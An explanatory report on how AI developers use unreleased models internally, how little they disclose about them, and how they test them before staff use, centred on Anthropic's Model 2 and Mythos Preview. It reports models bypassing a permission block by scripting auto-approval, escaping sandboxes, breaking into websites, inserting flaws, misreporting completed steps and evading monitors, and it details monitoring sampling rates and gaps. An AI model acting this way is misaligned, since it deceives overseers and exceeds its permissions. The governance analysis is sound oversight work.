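# AI models kept internal but used for development: disclosure, and confidence when pre-release tests are skipped

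## What it means to keep a model internal

A company that trains a large AI model can have its own engineers write software and run experiments with it for months, and never offer it to anyone else. Researchers call this internal deployment. It has become a subject in AI governance because developers tie many of their safety tests, and most of what they publish, to a model's release. A model that is never released can therefore be used for a great deal of consequential work with fewer safety tests and very little public information about it.

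*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer from the research organisation Apollo Research, predicted that a growing number of systems would stay inside their companies, possibly for as long as they were in use, but acknowledged that the public knew little about what companies were already doing. Specific cases became public in 2026. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed a model stronger than Claude Mythos 5, until then its most capable known model, and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, cancelled a launch planned for October.

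### From training run to release

To train a large language model, a developer first passes enormous quantities of text through a neural network and adjusts the network's internal numbers until it predicts the text well. OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs (specialised chips) at a site in Texas to train GPT-6 Astra, its flagship of September 2026, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Engineers call the product of this first stage a base model. They then shape it by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks in practice environments and software rewards the attempts that succeed. During training, the developer saves copies of the model, known as checkpoints. Two checkpoints from one training run can differ considerably in ability and conduct, and the developer can train several variants from either, so one model name often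 covers several related models.

Staff may start using a model well before customers do. According to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*, Anthropic observed Claude Opus 4.6 aggressively acquiring authentication tokens, a kind of login credential, during what it called "internal pilot usage". Such use gets work done and also produces evidence about how the model behaves.

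Much of the work is coding. Stix and colleagues note that by 2024 Google was generating more than a quarter of its new code with AI. They also list helping with chip design and generating and filtering training data, which means later models learn partly from what earlier ones wrote. Models also take part in research. OpenAI told reporters that Astra was its first model trained with significant supervision from other models.

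Staff also run agents, which are models given tools and a goal that work through many steps without a person directing each one. One Anthropic engineer gave Claude Fable 5.2 an empty folder and asked it to design an operating system. By the company's account in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, the model coordinated more than 1,000 subordinate agents around the clock for eight days, and the resulting system boots on a laptop.

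Several groups had Fable 5.2 before the public did. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that during prerelease testing the model helped the company's engineers finish software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. Selected partners had a preview for some time, according to Denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше*. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that three outside bodies also tested the underlying model: the UK government's AI Security Institute, Frontier Design, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released the model as Fable, which anyone can use and which has strong filters on biology and cybersecurity, and as Mythos, which has looser filters and which organisations must apply to use.

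### What developers test and what they publish

A developer's pre-deployment assessment is the set of tests it runs before releasing a model. Capability tests measure what the model can do. Anthropic, for instance, tested Mythos 5.2 on 1,829 software vulnerabilities that others had already published, and the model rediscovered 89.6% of them. Such a score depends partly on elicitation, which means giving the model the instructions, tools and computing time it needs to show its full ability. A careless tester can get a low score from a strong model. The score also depends on how hard the test is. When models score close to the maximum, testers call the test saturated, because it can no longer measure gains in ability.

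Alignment tests check whether a model does what its developer and users want, even when a shortcut is available. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and a model could solve most of them only by getting out. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Anthropic cautions that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion that it was being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model, which makes its behaviour in tests a weaker guide to its behaviour in actual use. Developers also run safeguard tests, which check whether the filters around a model stop dangerous requests.

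A company safety framework connects these results to decisions. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards. For example, in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon (the CB-1 threshold). It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not yet replace the rare experts needed to develop a novel weapon (the CB-2 threshold).

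A system card describes one model's capabilities, tests and risks, and developers usually publish it at release. OpenAI, for example, promised details of its GPT-6 Astra testing in the system card "at launch". A model that hasn't been launched therefore usually has no system card. Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report, which covers the risk from all models under its policy, whether released or not. The report appears every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), and describes models and events up to a set day, the coverage date. If staff start using a new model the day after, the public may wait months to read about it in the next report.

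Some developers also run a shorter check, called a pre-internal-deployment review, before they give their own staff access to a model. For Astra, OpenAI describes "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use". "Blocking" means that staff can't use the model until the result is in.

### Defining internal deployment

Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making an AI system "available for access and/or usage exclusively for the developing organization". The definition is clear about who has the model, but it is too wide in one place and too narrow in another. It takes in a model that only a test team ever touches. It leaves out a model that the company sells and also relies on at home, though the risks of use inside the company do not vanish when customers get access too. A definition better suited to questions of safety is this: internal deployment is the use of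 a model by its developer's own staff and systems for real work, as opposed to merely testing it. "Systems" belongs there because automated processes can call a model with no person at the keyboard. (Legislators have drawn the line in other ways.)

Whether a use counts as internal deployment or testing depends on its purpose, though testing can also do damage. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn't be trusted* reports that in the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's internal agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI was evaluating the agents, not using them for its work, so the episode was not internal deployment.

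Release is separate from internal use because it concerns people outside the developer. A model is unreleased when nobody outside the developer can use it, except any evaluators with access to test it. In a restricted release, selected customers or partners can use it. A release is delayed if the developer still plans to go ahead with it, and cancelled if the developer has given up on it. Staff may be using the model heavily in any of these situations, or not at all.

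GPT-6 Astra passed through several stages of release in a month. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release on 7 August 2026 because of the model's abilities in cybersecurity, and that a White House official said the company had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay. On 3 September OpenAI announced that a limited set of organisations would get the model first, with the most advanced cybersecurity functions kept for a still smaller group of testers. A model can thus be on its way to general release while some of its functions remain restricted.

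### Hard cases

Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected partners. This was a restricted release, since people outside the company could run the model on their own problems and find its faults. In its risk report on the model, Anthropic counts it among those "released to date", though in ordinary speech one might say that the company withheld it.

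OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September 2026 because the model did not meet the company's safety standards, according to Moon (2026), *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, which cites The New York Times. The model wrote better than its predecessors and finished more demanding tasks without help, according to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*. But it was less honest with users about what it had and had not done, went ahead without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools where that might have been unsafe. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare* reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision and gave no new date. Six weeks later, Hindustan Times was still comparing Anthropic's newest models with GPT-6 Astra, which suggests that 6.1 had not come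 out.

OpenAI hopes to build future GPT-6 models on the same base model, Digital Trends reports, so part of what it cancelled may reach the public in another form. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision by referring to the standard for models the company ships to users. Her explanation leaves open whether OpenAI's own staff may keep working with the cancelled model.

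OpenAI's mathematics model is closer to a borderline case. In October 2026, the company published manuscripts the model had produced but did not release the model itself. Outside mathematicians can check the arguments but cannot give the model their own problems, so it counts as unreleased. It was also internally deployed, because OpenAI used it to do real mathematics. The manuscripts are good evidence of what the model can do at its best in one field, but not of how it behaves.

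A startup's announcement in November shows how loosely people use the label "internal". Physical Superintelligence published what it presented as a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a problem about the limits of quantum computing, and credited a non-public Anthropic model that it had run inside its own system. According to Denar.mk, Anthropic neither confirmed nor denied that the model was Fable 5.2. If a startup could run the model for its own research, the model was on restricted release rather than internal, whether or not it was Fable 5.2.

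The hardest case is an internal model with a released relative. Mythos 5.2 is, according to the AI blogger thezvi, a variant of a model known outside Anthropic as Model 3. METR tested an early version that "was stronger on AI R&D capabilities than the released model". A likely reason is that, as Help Net Security reports, Anthropic deliberately limited gains during training in certain skills that could speed up AI development, such as designing better language model architectures. The two versions therefore need separate entries. Mythos 5.2 is released and has a system card, but its scores on AI research, the ability that matters most inside an AI company, may understate what the stronger version can do.

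### Discarded experiments and working models

An "unreleased" model is one that customers can't use, but unreleased models vary widely in importance. Anthropic told the news site Axios that it routinely trains "many different exploratory versions of models that we don't intend to release" (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Many of these versions are unlikely to interest anyone outside the company. Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 discussed two unreleased models, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. Model 1 was broadly similar to Mythos 5, and Anthropic did not expect it to be widely used inside or outside the company. Anthropic also counted Model 2 among the exploratory versions, although it was more capable than Mythos 5 and heavily used for coding and agentic work.

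Anthropic kept more models internal after Model 2. The company gave evaluators access to internal data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and they learned of Models 2, 3 and 4, whose training ended between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The same list includes an unreleased model from 2022. The word "internal" covers all four, though staff were using the newest for their daily work and the 2022 model is now of historical interest.

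The case for disclosure is much stronger for the working model than for an experiment that nobody uses. Unlike the experiment, the working model can leave code in the company's systems and text in the next model's training data, and a fault that its developer has missed can spread by either route. Outsiders who see only the products also misjudge how far the technology has come and how fast it is moving.

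Two estimates of Anthropic's recent progress give a small measured example of that last effect. In the system card for a model named Haiku 5.5, Anthropic put its recent progress at 1.7 times the earlier rate. METR estimated 1.9 times and said its figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not launched, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The gap is modest, and METR's 95% confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, includes Anthropic's figure. The shape of the curve may matter more. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi argues that with public models alone, one could still maintain that Anthropic had made a single jump with Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace, but the internal models make that reading hard to hold.

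A shelved model can still matter. The faults that got GPT-6.1 Astra shelved are worth knowing about, and a developer can return to a discarded model or train a new one from it. But an outsider learns almost nothing from knowing only that a company holds an unreleased model. Outsiders need to know whether staff and automated systems rely on it, for what work, and how far it exceeds the best model they can examine.

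## Tests before internal use and tests before release

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, Anthropic tested how far the model could help people make chemical and biological weapons, how far it could automate AI research, and whether it was dangerously misaligned. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.8 did not exceed the capabilities of its most capable model, but it still ran a wide range of tests and published the results, as it does for models it releases to customers. It ran fewer tests on Model 2, a stronger model that it kept internal.

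A developer could require tests before it gives its own staff access to a model, before it releases the model to the public, or both.

### What the company frameworks require

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, took effect on 8 July 2026. Two clauses require Anthropic to publish an analysis of a single model without waiting for the next Risk Report. One applies when Anthropic releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. The other gives Anthropic 30 days to publish after "determining that we have an internally deployed model" whose risks significantly exceed those of all the models it has analysed.

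The 30 days start when Anthropic concludes that the model poses significantly greater risks, which may be well after staff start using it. If staff start on 1 March and Anthropic reaches that conclusion on 20 March, the analysis is due by 19 April, seven weeks after use began. If Anthropic concludes that the increase in risk is not significant, it does not have to produce a separate analysis.

The internal clause also covers fewer dangers. Both clauses cover misalignment and automated research, but only the release clause covers chemical and biological weapons. A likely reason is that a company has few employees. When Anthropic revised its policy in May 2025, it reasoned that its weapons scenarios involved many people with access to models without safeguards. This reasoning is sensible, but it assumes that the model stays within the company and that no employee misuses it.

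Similarly, the periodic Risk Report covers every released model automatically, but an internal model only if Anthropic has judged its risks significantly greater than those in an earlier report. At a minimum, the policy requires Anthropic to include any internal model it is using for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". Anthropic must also explain how it decided to open such models to staff between reports, and discuss whether those decisions still appear reasonable given what it has since learned.

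These are all duties to publish. Version 3.4 does not require Anthropic to test a model before its staff start using it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi complains that version 3.0 sets no conditions a model must meet before release either, so Anthropic can "just release things". The company's heavier testing before release is therefore largely a matter of practice. One conditional promise comes closer to a requirement. If Anthropic has a model that crosses its threshold for automating AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

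Version 2.0 of the policy, from October 2024, required Anthropic to carry out a comprehensive assessment after either a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements made after the main training run. Effective compute combines the computing power spent on training with improvements in method. A model could meet either condition even if it was never released. According to thezvi, Anthropic dropped the compute checkpoints in version 3.0.

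OpenAI and Google DeepMind have tied their requirements to how dangerous a model is. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI required safeguards before deployment for models with High capability and, for those at the next level, Critical, also during development, before outsiders have access. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework provides for a review of the safety argument before the external launch of a model that has reached certain danger levels. In September 2025 the company extended such reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Such rules can cover an internal model, but only if the developer has tested it well enough to know which level it has reached.

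What a company does may go further than its framework: OpenAI's blocking evaluation of GPT-6 Astra, for example, came before internal use.

*Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, proposes a broader trigger than Anthropic's. A developer would have to write a risk report whenever it deployed a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and argue in the report why the model is safe to deploy. Anthropic's clause covers a jump in capability only if the company decides that it brings significantly more risk.

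### One day of testing for Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic introduced its review before internal use with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it later gave to selected partners. Before then, staff could use a new checkpoint as soon as the company judged it ready based on evaluations run during training. Early checkpoints could therefore be used with coding tools that let them act on their own. Anthropic explains in the model's system card that the model had become so much more capable during training that it wanted a safeguard against a misaligned version harming the company from within.

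For 24 hours, Anthropic let only a small testing group use the first version of the model fit for deployment, and kept it out of internal agentic tools such as Claude Code, its coding assistant. In that time, specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model's network) ran about a dozen lightweight assessments in parallel.

Several of these assessments covered the model's behaviour. An automated auditor tested the model in many staged situations. The team then repeated the audit on a variant whose internal activity it had altered to suppress awareness of being evaluated, since a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. The team also gave the model a week's worth of real prompts that staff had sent to coding agents, and reviewed the model's recent behaviour in training. Security specialists tested whether the model would steal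 its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) or the company's most important cryptographic keys.

The team also measured how well the model could evade safeguards and how much it could work out without writing its reasoning down, since both abilities would make misconduct harder to catch. It checked whether the model was sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, in the evaluations of dangerous capabilities. The team combined the findings into a single recommendation, which research leaders reviewed before Anthropic lifted the block.

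The team recommended going ahead. It found no evidence that the model was consistently pursuing goals of its own, and the model refused to help steal weights or keys even under pressure. Although the review took only a day, it also identified problems for Anthropic to watch for. The model was better than its predecessor at completing a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. It sometimes claimed to have carried out steps that it hadn't, and in difficult mathematics it knowingly submitted incorrect proofs.

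However, it missed the most concerning behaviour, which Anthropic reports emerged only later, while staff were using the model under monitoring. The company recorded a few dozen significant incidents during internal deployment, nearly all with earlier versions of the model. In one case, a control blocked an early version from starting another agent with permission checks switched off. The model then started the agent with ordinary permissions and wrote a script that approved each permission prompt by simulating a keypress.

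Anthropic gives several reasons why the review missed such things. The automated auditor had trouble simulating the very long working sessions in which the company most expected problems. A small group of testers could not reproduce the variety of tasks that a whole workforce brings. The 24-hour limit encouraged people to focus on the most blatant failures. Many of the worst behaviours were also rare, so finding them required a large number of transcripts.

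Tests can easily miss rare behaviour. Anthropic's monitoring found attempts to get round restrictions in less than 0.01% of the model's completions (one in 10,000). If the true rate is exactly one in 10,000 and completions are independent, a tester who examines 1,000 completions has about a 10% chance of seeing at least one attempt, and needs about 30,000 for a 95% chance. Anthropic also found clearly dishonest behaviour, at a rate below 0.0002%. When early versions were asked to find security flaws in a piece of software, they occasionally inserted flaws and presented them as though they had been there already, though only inside a sandbox. At two cases per million, a tester would need about 1.5 million completions for a 95% chance of seeing one. Testers can improve their chances by building situations that provoke the behaviour, but they have to think of the right situations first.

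The assessment for the system card was much larger. Although only selected partners were to get Mythos Preview, Anthropic assessed its alignment to the standard of a full public release. Staff read hundreds or thousands of transcripts by hand and generated tens or hundreds of thousands more for targeted tests. Experts spent many hundreds of hours on the work, and outside groups also tested the model's behaviour. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for the model lists pilot use by staff among its sources of evidence on alignment, and a review before internal use could not have included that evidence.

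### Staged access and older checkpoints

Anthropic said it would repeat the exercise for future models, and section 2.18 of its August 2026 Risk Report covers the review before internal deployment. According to thezvi, this review has a "much shorter duration" than the main one, for practical reasons, and consists mostly of discussions among key stakeholders. The reviewers must rely largely or entirely on evidence from older checkpoints. Anthropic also first deployed Model 2 in a limited way, in places with better controls, before widening access.

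The limited stage is better than a single decision after a day of tests. One difficulty with Mythos Preview was that a small group of testers could not give it the variety of tasks found in real work, while opening the model to everybody would have defeated the purpose of holding it back. The limited stage partly addresses both problems, because the model works on real tasks and in long sessions under close controls that limit the damage if it does something unexpected. The stage's value depends on what Anthropic looks for, how long it lasts, and whether a bad result would stop the company from widening access.

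Developers rely on assessments of older checkpoints because a thorough assessment takes much longer than a day, and they usually keep training the model in the meantime. By the time a checkpoint is good enough for staff to want it, the completed assessments are of earlier checkpoints. The company can wait for new results, or it can argue that the new checkpoint is similar enough to the earlier ones for their results to apply.

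That argument is stronger when the older checkpoint showed a dangerous capability than when it didn't. The newer checkpoint can probably do anything dangerous that the older one could, but it may also succeed where the older one failed, because the developer has kept training the model to make it more capable. This is only a rule of thumb, since METR found that an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2 was stronger at AI research than the version Anthropic released.

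Further training can improve or worsen a model's conduct. Anthropic adjusted its training of Mythos Preview several times in response to bad behaviour, and it believes the final version is greatly improved. Judging that version by its predecessors' incidents would have been too harsh. But during training, the model also occasionally got round network restrictions and downloaded data that let it take a shortcut through its task. If training rewards such a shortcut, the next checkpoint could behave worse than the one testers examined.

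Developers could narrow the gap by running the long assessments on an older checkpoint and a short set on the exact version that staff are about to receive. In the Mythos Preview review, Anthropic ran a dozen assessments on the first deployable version in a single day, which shows that the short set is feasible. The company later concluded that it should rehearse the tests on an even earlier checkpoint, so that technical problems would not use up the testing time. The final judgement would then have to depend less on the older checkpoint.

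### Whether the main review should come first

thezvi welcomes the existence of the review but questions its place in the sequence. If internal deployment is where the greatest danger lies, he suggests, the main review should come before staff use the model widely. He puts this as something "one could argue" and concedes that fresher evidence would be expensive. He expects, though, that the answer will increasingly have to be "yes we know it is expensive, though".

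Anthropic's own list of dangers supports him. In its risk update for Mythos Preview, Anthropic considers whether a model might undermine safety research, insert hidden weaknesses into code to help later models, or poison those models' training data. All of these can happen inside the company before any customer has access. Anthropic writes that Mythos Preview had the opportunity to perform most of the actions on its list, because staff used it across research, model training and security. Because internal use itself creates these dangers, an alignment assessment finished just before release comes after much of the risk.

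Misuse by customers, by contrast, mostly begins when they get access, so a developer could reasonably run the alignment tests before wide internal use and leave some of the misuse tests until release. But until it runs those tests, the developer will not know how dangerous a stolen copy of the model would be.

The practical reply to thezvi is that long testing suits a finished product better than a model that changes every few weeks. Anthropic's first policy called for a comprehensive assessment every three months, and Anthropic found that this schedule forced teams to spend their time on frequent evaluations instead of more thorough testing and better methods. Fully assessing every exploratory version that a company trains would take a great deal of experts' time, mostly on models that hardly anyone uses.

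But thezvi's objection concerns *widespread* internal use, and a company needs a full assessment only for the few models it is about to rely on heavily. The developer also doesn't need to repeat the full assessment for every new checkpoint of such a model, if it reruns the most important tests and does another full assessment when capability jumps. Cost is therefore a good reason not to test every experiment at length, but a much weaker reason to give most of the company access to a model after only a short review.

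A harder objection to answer is that some of the most important evidence doesn't exist until people use the model. If Anthropic had finished its assessment before giving staff access to Mythos Preview, it would have missed the working sessions in which the worst behaviour appeared. A company can address this by staging access: it lets a limited group use the model under controls, includes the evidence from that use in its main review, and completes the review before opening the model to everyone. This would delay wide use, perhaps by some weeks, which is a real drawback for a company that wants its best model to help develop the next one. The delay seems worth it for a model with a large jump in capability, given what Anthropic missed in its one-day review of Mythos Preview.

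A main review held before internal use would still miss some faults. Anthropic's models broke into real websites three times during an evaluation in which, as thezvi recounts, they had internet access that the company had not intended. In a later assessment of its cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise deliberately misconfigured so that the model cannot solve it within the permitted scope. Anthropic still finds it difficult to reliably identify the most concerning behaviour before release.

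For this reason developers also monitor internal use. At Anthropic, other Claude models read records of the internal models' actions and flag signs of sabotage, deception or attempts to escape observation. After further automatic filtering, researchers examine about 50 of the flagged sessions a week, according to thezvi. Monitoring covers real work on a scale that no test can match, and with Mythos Preview it found what the tests had missed. But reviewers read the records after the model has acted, so they can help repair bad code, though they may be too late to recover stolen weights.

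## Anthropic's Model 2: what was disclosed and what was not tested

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its staff were relying heavily on a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5. It called this model Model 2 and had no plans to release it. The disclosure came in the company's second Risk Report, which has a coverage date of 15 July. Model 2 had not gone through Anthropic's full pre-deployment assessment, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

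### Capability and uses

Anthropic described Model 2 mainly by comparing it with Mythos 5. Customers could try Mythos 5 as Fable 5, the version Anthropic had released for general use with extra safeguards, but they had to rely on Anthropic's account of how far Model 2 exceeded it.

Anthropic described Model 2 as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5". It was better in some areas and worse in others, according to passages quoted in *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong. SiliconANGLE quotes Anthropic as calling Model 2 a "noticeable improvement on Mythos 5 for many tasks relevant to internal use".

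Anthropic added that the improvement was smaller than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview earlier in the year. That earlier step was very large. Mythos Preview could find severe software vulnerabilities automatically and in large numbers, which Anthropic's earlier models could not. thezvi thinks it was worth several ordinary releases, and infers from Anthropic's choice of comparison that Model 2 is also several releases ahead for internal purposes. This inference is weak, because a modest improvement would also be smaller than the step to Mythos Preview.

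Staff used Model 2 to write software, run agents, generate training data and automate other engineering work. Axios reports that they also used Mythos 5 heavily for the same kinds of work, so Model 2 did not replace it. Model 1, the report's other unreleased model, was only about as capable as Mythos 5 and matters much less here.

### The capability index and CoBench

Anthropic gave two measurements of how much stronger Model 2 was, and they differ considerably.

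One is a general capability index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale. The research institute Epoch AI publishes such an index, and Anthropic maintains its own version, the AECI. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and each model has an ability, C, on the same scale. The model's expected score on the benchmark is then roughly 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))), where a describes how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Finding the values of C, D and a that best fit all the scores at once makes it possible to compare two models even if they did not take exactly the same tests.

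Secondary accounts of the Risk Report put Mythos Preview at 158.9 on Anthropic's index, Mythos 5 at 161.3 and Model 2 at 162.8. Model 2 leads Mythos 5 by 1.5 points, which thezvi equates with about a month of progress at the usual rate. The Next Web notes that the error bars are wide, so the true lead could be noticeably larger or close to zero. These figures are not directly comparable with those on Epoch's public leaderboard. A day after publishing its system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic reworded one section to clarify that its index was a separate, internal version.

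The formula also shows why an index of this kind is less precise for the strongest models. Suppose a is 0.1. On a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's ability, a gain of 1.5 points raises the expected score from 50% to about 54%. On a benchmark 40 points easier, the same gain raises it from 98.2% to 98.4%, a difference that a tester could hardly distinguish from chance. An index based largely on easy benchmarks therefore gives only a rough estimate of a strong model's ability.

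The other measurement is CoBench, a test that Anthropic built from problems that came up inside the company and that people eventually solved. The model has to diagnose the root cause of each problem. Anthropic left out the problems that Mythos Preview could already solve reliably, which keeps the test from being saturated at once. According to thezvi, Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%.

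Model 2 scored 12.5 percentage points higher than Mythos 5 and failed on about a quarter fewer problems. That looks like more than a month of progress. thezvi suspects that the index underestimates Model 2, because Anthropic may not have bothered to give an internal model the broad range of skills that a general index measures. This is a guess, but it would fit Anthropic's remark that Model 2 was worse than Mythos 5 in some areas.

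The CoBench figures also call for caution. Mythos 5 scored 4.5 points below Mythos Preview, although it ranks higher on the index, so the size of Model 2's gain depends on the baseline. Against Mythos Preview, it gained only eight points. Even that lead may partly reflect how Anthropic chose the problems. It removed those that Mythos Preview solved reliably, which lowered Mythos Preview's score, probably by more than it lowered the score of a model with different strengths. Chance also affects the scores. If a test had 100 problems and the model attempted each one once, a score near 50% would have a standard error of about five points.

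By Anthropic's own estimate, a score of 85% on CoBench corresponds to a model that could fully substitute for its research staff. Model 2 scored 22 points below that, closing roughly a third of the gap that remained for Mythos 5. However, CoBench covers only part of a researcher's job. Every problem in it has a cause that somebody eventually found, while researchers also have to decide which questions are worth pursuing and work on some that turn out to have no answer.

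Anthropic concluded that its models could not "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers". thezvi agrees, but finds 62.8% remarkably high. He also notes that a substantial number of Anthropic's engineers thought models might fully replace junior employees within several months.

### What Anthropic tested and what it left out

The evidence on Model 2 came from a few measurements, a short review and the company's experience of using it.

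| Evidence | What Anthropic did for Model 2 |
|---|---|
| General capability index | Calculated a score, with wide error bars |
| CoBench | Ran the test; the model scored 62.8% |
| Review before internal use | Held a short review, mostly discussion, and relied mainly on older checkpoints |
| Limited internal deployment | Began in places with better controls, then widened access |
| Monitoring of internal use | Used other Claude models to read part of the traffic |
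| Full pre-deployment assessment | Did not complete it |

The last row covers a great deal, judging by Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, a released model. The card's chapter on dangerous capabilities has separate evaluations for known and novel biological weapons. Those for novel weapons include designing RNA sequences and predicting whether altered shells of AAV, a virus used in gene therapy, will still package their genetic material. Other sections cover autonomy, the capability index and internal measures of AI research. Customers and outside scientists can look up Opus 5's results for all of these.

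The most likely reason for the gap is Anthropic's release plans. It wrote of Model 2 in the report, "We do not currently have plans to release this model externally." That would justify delaying tests of misuse by customers, but not the alignment tests, since Model 2 was already writing code and generating data inside the company.

Anthropic included Model 2 in its assessment of misalignment risk. It defines misalignment as any computation in a model that could influence the output and that a reasonable, fully informed person would consider unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution (Anthropic's document setting out how Claude should behave). It divides the risk into known faults, unknown faults that would appear across a broad range of situations, and unknown faults that would appear only in particular situations. For each kind, the risk is the probability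 that the fault exists, multiplied by the harm it would cause and by the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent.

Anthropic expresses the resulting judgements in words rather than numbers. It considers a severe and widespread unknown fault very unlikely, because such a fault would probably have shown up in training or evaluation. It also expects little harm from faults confined to particular situations, but says it is less confident about those.

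Model 2 had undergone less evaluation, so a widespread fault had fewer chances to show up. thezvi accepts Anthropic's claim about widespread faults, "assuming Model 2 is like other Claudes in this". This is plausible for a model from the same developer, but developers normally check it with a full alignment assessment.

Another part of the argument is that Anthropic's models are bad at hiding things. In tests, they reasoned poorly when they could not write down their steps, and they were not good at keeping a plan out of their written reasoning or at disguising their actions. Anthropic acknowledges that it may be underestimating their ability to conceal things, since a model that was good at concealment might conceal that too. It also accepts that many of its other claims would fail if it were wrong about this.

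With fewer tests behind Model 2, more depends on monitoring, and Anthropic monitors some kinds of work much more closely than others. thezvi's summary of the arrangements gives the proportions:

- A monitor based on Claude Opus 4.6 reads the output of most internal users when the model has reasoned at length. It covers all such traffic from the most common agent tools, and 5% of the rest where there are signs of tool use.
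- A monitor based on Claude Opus 4.8 reads prompts as well as outputs. It covers a quarter of the traffic from the most common coding agents in which the model might take an action with real consequences.
- For other internal traffic the share is 0.2% where there are signs of tool use, plus an inconsistent 0.02% of everything.

This suits coding and agentic work, two of the main uses of Model 2. It may suit data generation less well, because a model can write training examples without using tools, and this work could fall into the category that Anthropic samples at 0.02%. But poisoning the training data of future models is one of the eight routes to catastrophe that Anthropic lists in the same report.

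The automatic filtering that follows cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of the cases Anthropic measured, it also threw out most of the genuine alarms. thezvi thinks these losses are probably tolerable if they are random, because repeated misconduct would still come to light, but worrying if they follow a pattern a model could learn.

Anthropic knew of weaknesses in the system, including some simple ways to switch the monitoring off. Model 2 did not mention them when asked to guess the system's most important weaknesses, and neither did Mythos 5 or earlier models. This is mildly reassuring, since the models may not have thought of these weaknesses, but they could also have thought of them and chosen not to say so.

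### The August risk ratings

Anthropic gave its models separate risk ratings for misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. It treats known and novel weapons separately, so some readers count four ratings. The cybersecurity blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that two of the four got worse but neither rose above "low".

The rating for misalignment went from "very low" to "low". On 25 June, Anthropic had corrected the alignment risk in the summary of its Mythos 5 system card from "low" to "very low". Between then and the August report, the company discovered that its models had broken into real websites three times during a cybersecurity evaluation. Thezvi reports that the models had open internet access 141,006 times in that evaluation, or about one attack per 47,000 instances, and that Anthropic noticed only when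 events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

Anthropic gave these incidents as its reason for the new rating. It thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but chose "low" because it had become less certain. Anthropic repeated this explanation in its system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, citing "our increased uncertainty in light of recent incident disclosures". SiliconANGLE reports that an unreleased model carried out one of the attacks, but this does not establish that the model was Model 2. Anthropic did not attribute the higher rating to Model 2's abilities. thezvi is inclined to call the risk medium.

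Anthropic kept its rating for automated research at "low", but had less confidence in it. The company's threshold is reached when automation doubles the pace of progress from what it was before AI began to speed it up. Anthropic regards this as an early warning of a feedback loop in which a year brings progress equivalent to a thousandfold or even a ten-billionfold increase in computing resources. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its products. The company said that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

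The loss of confidence had two causes. There were early signs of acceleration, and the company's most concrete tests had become saturated.

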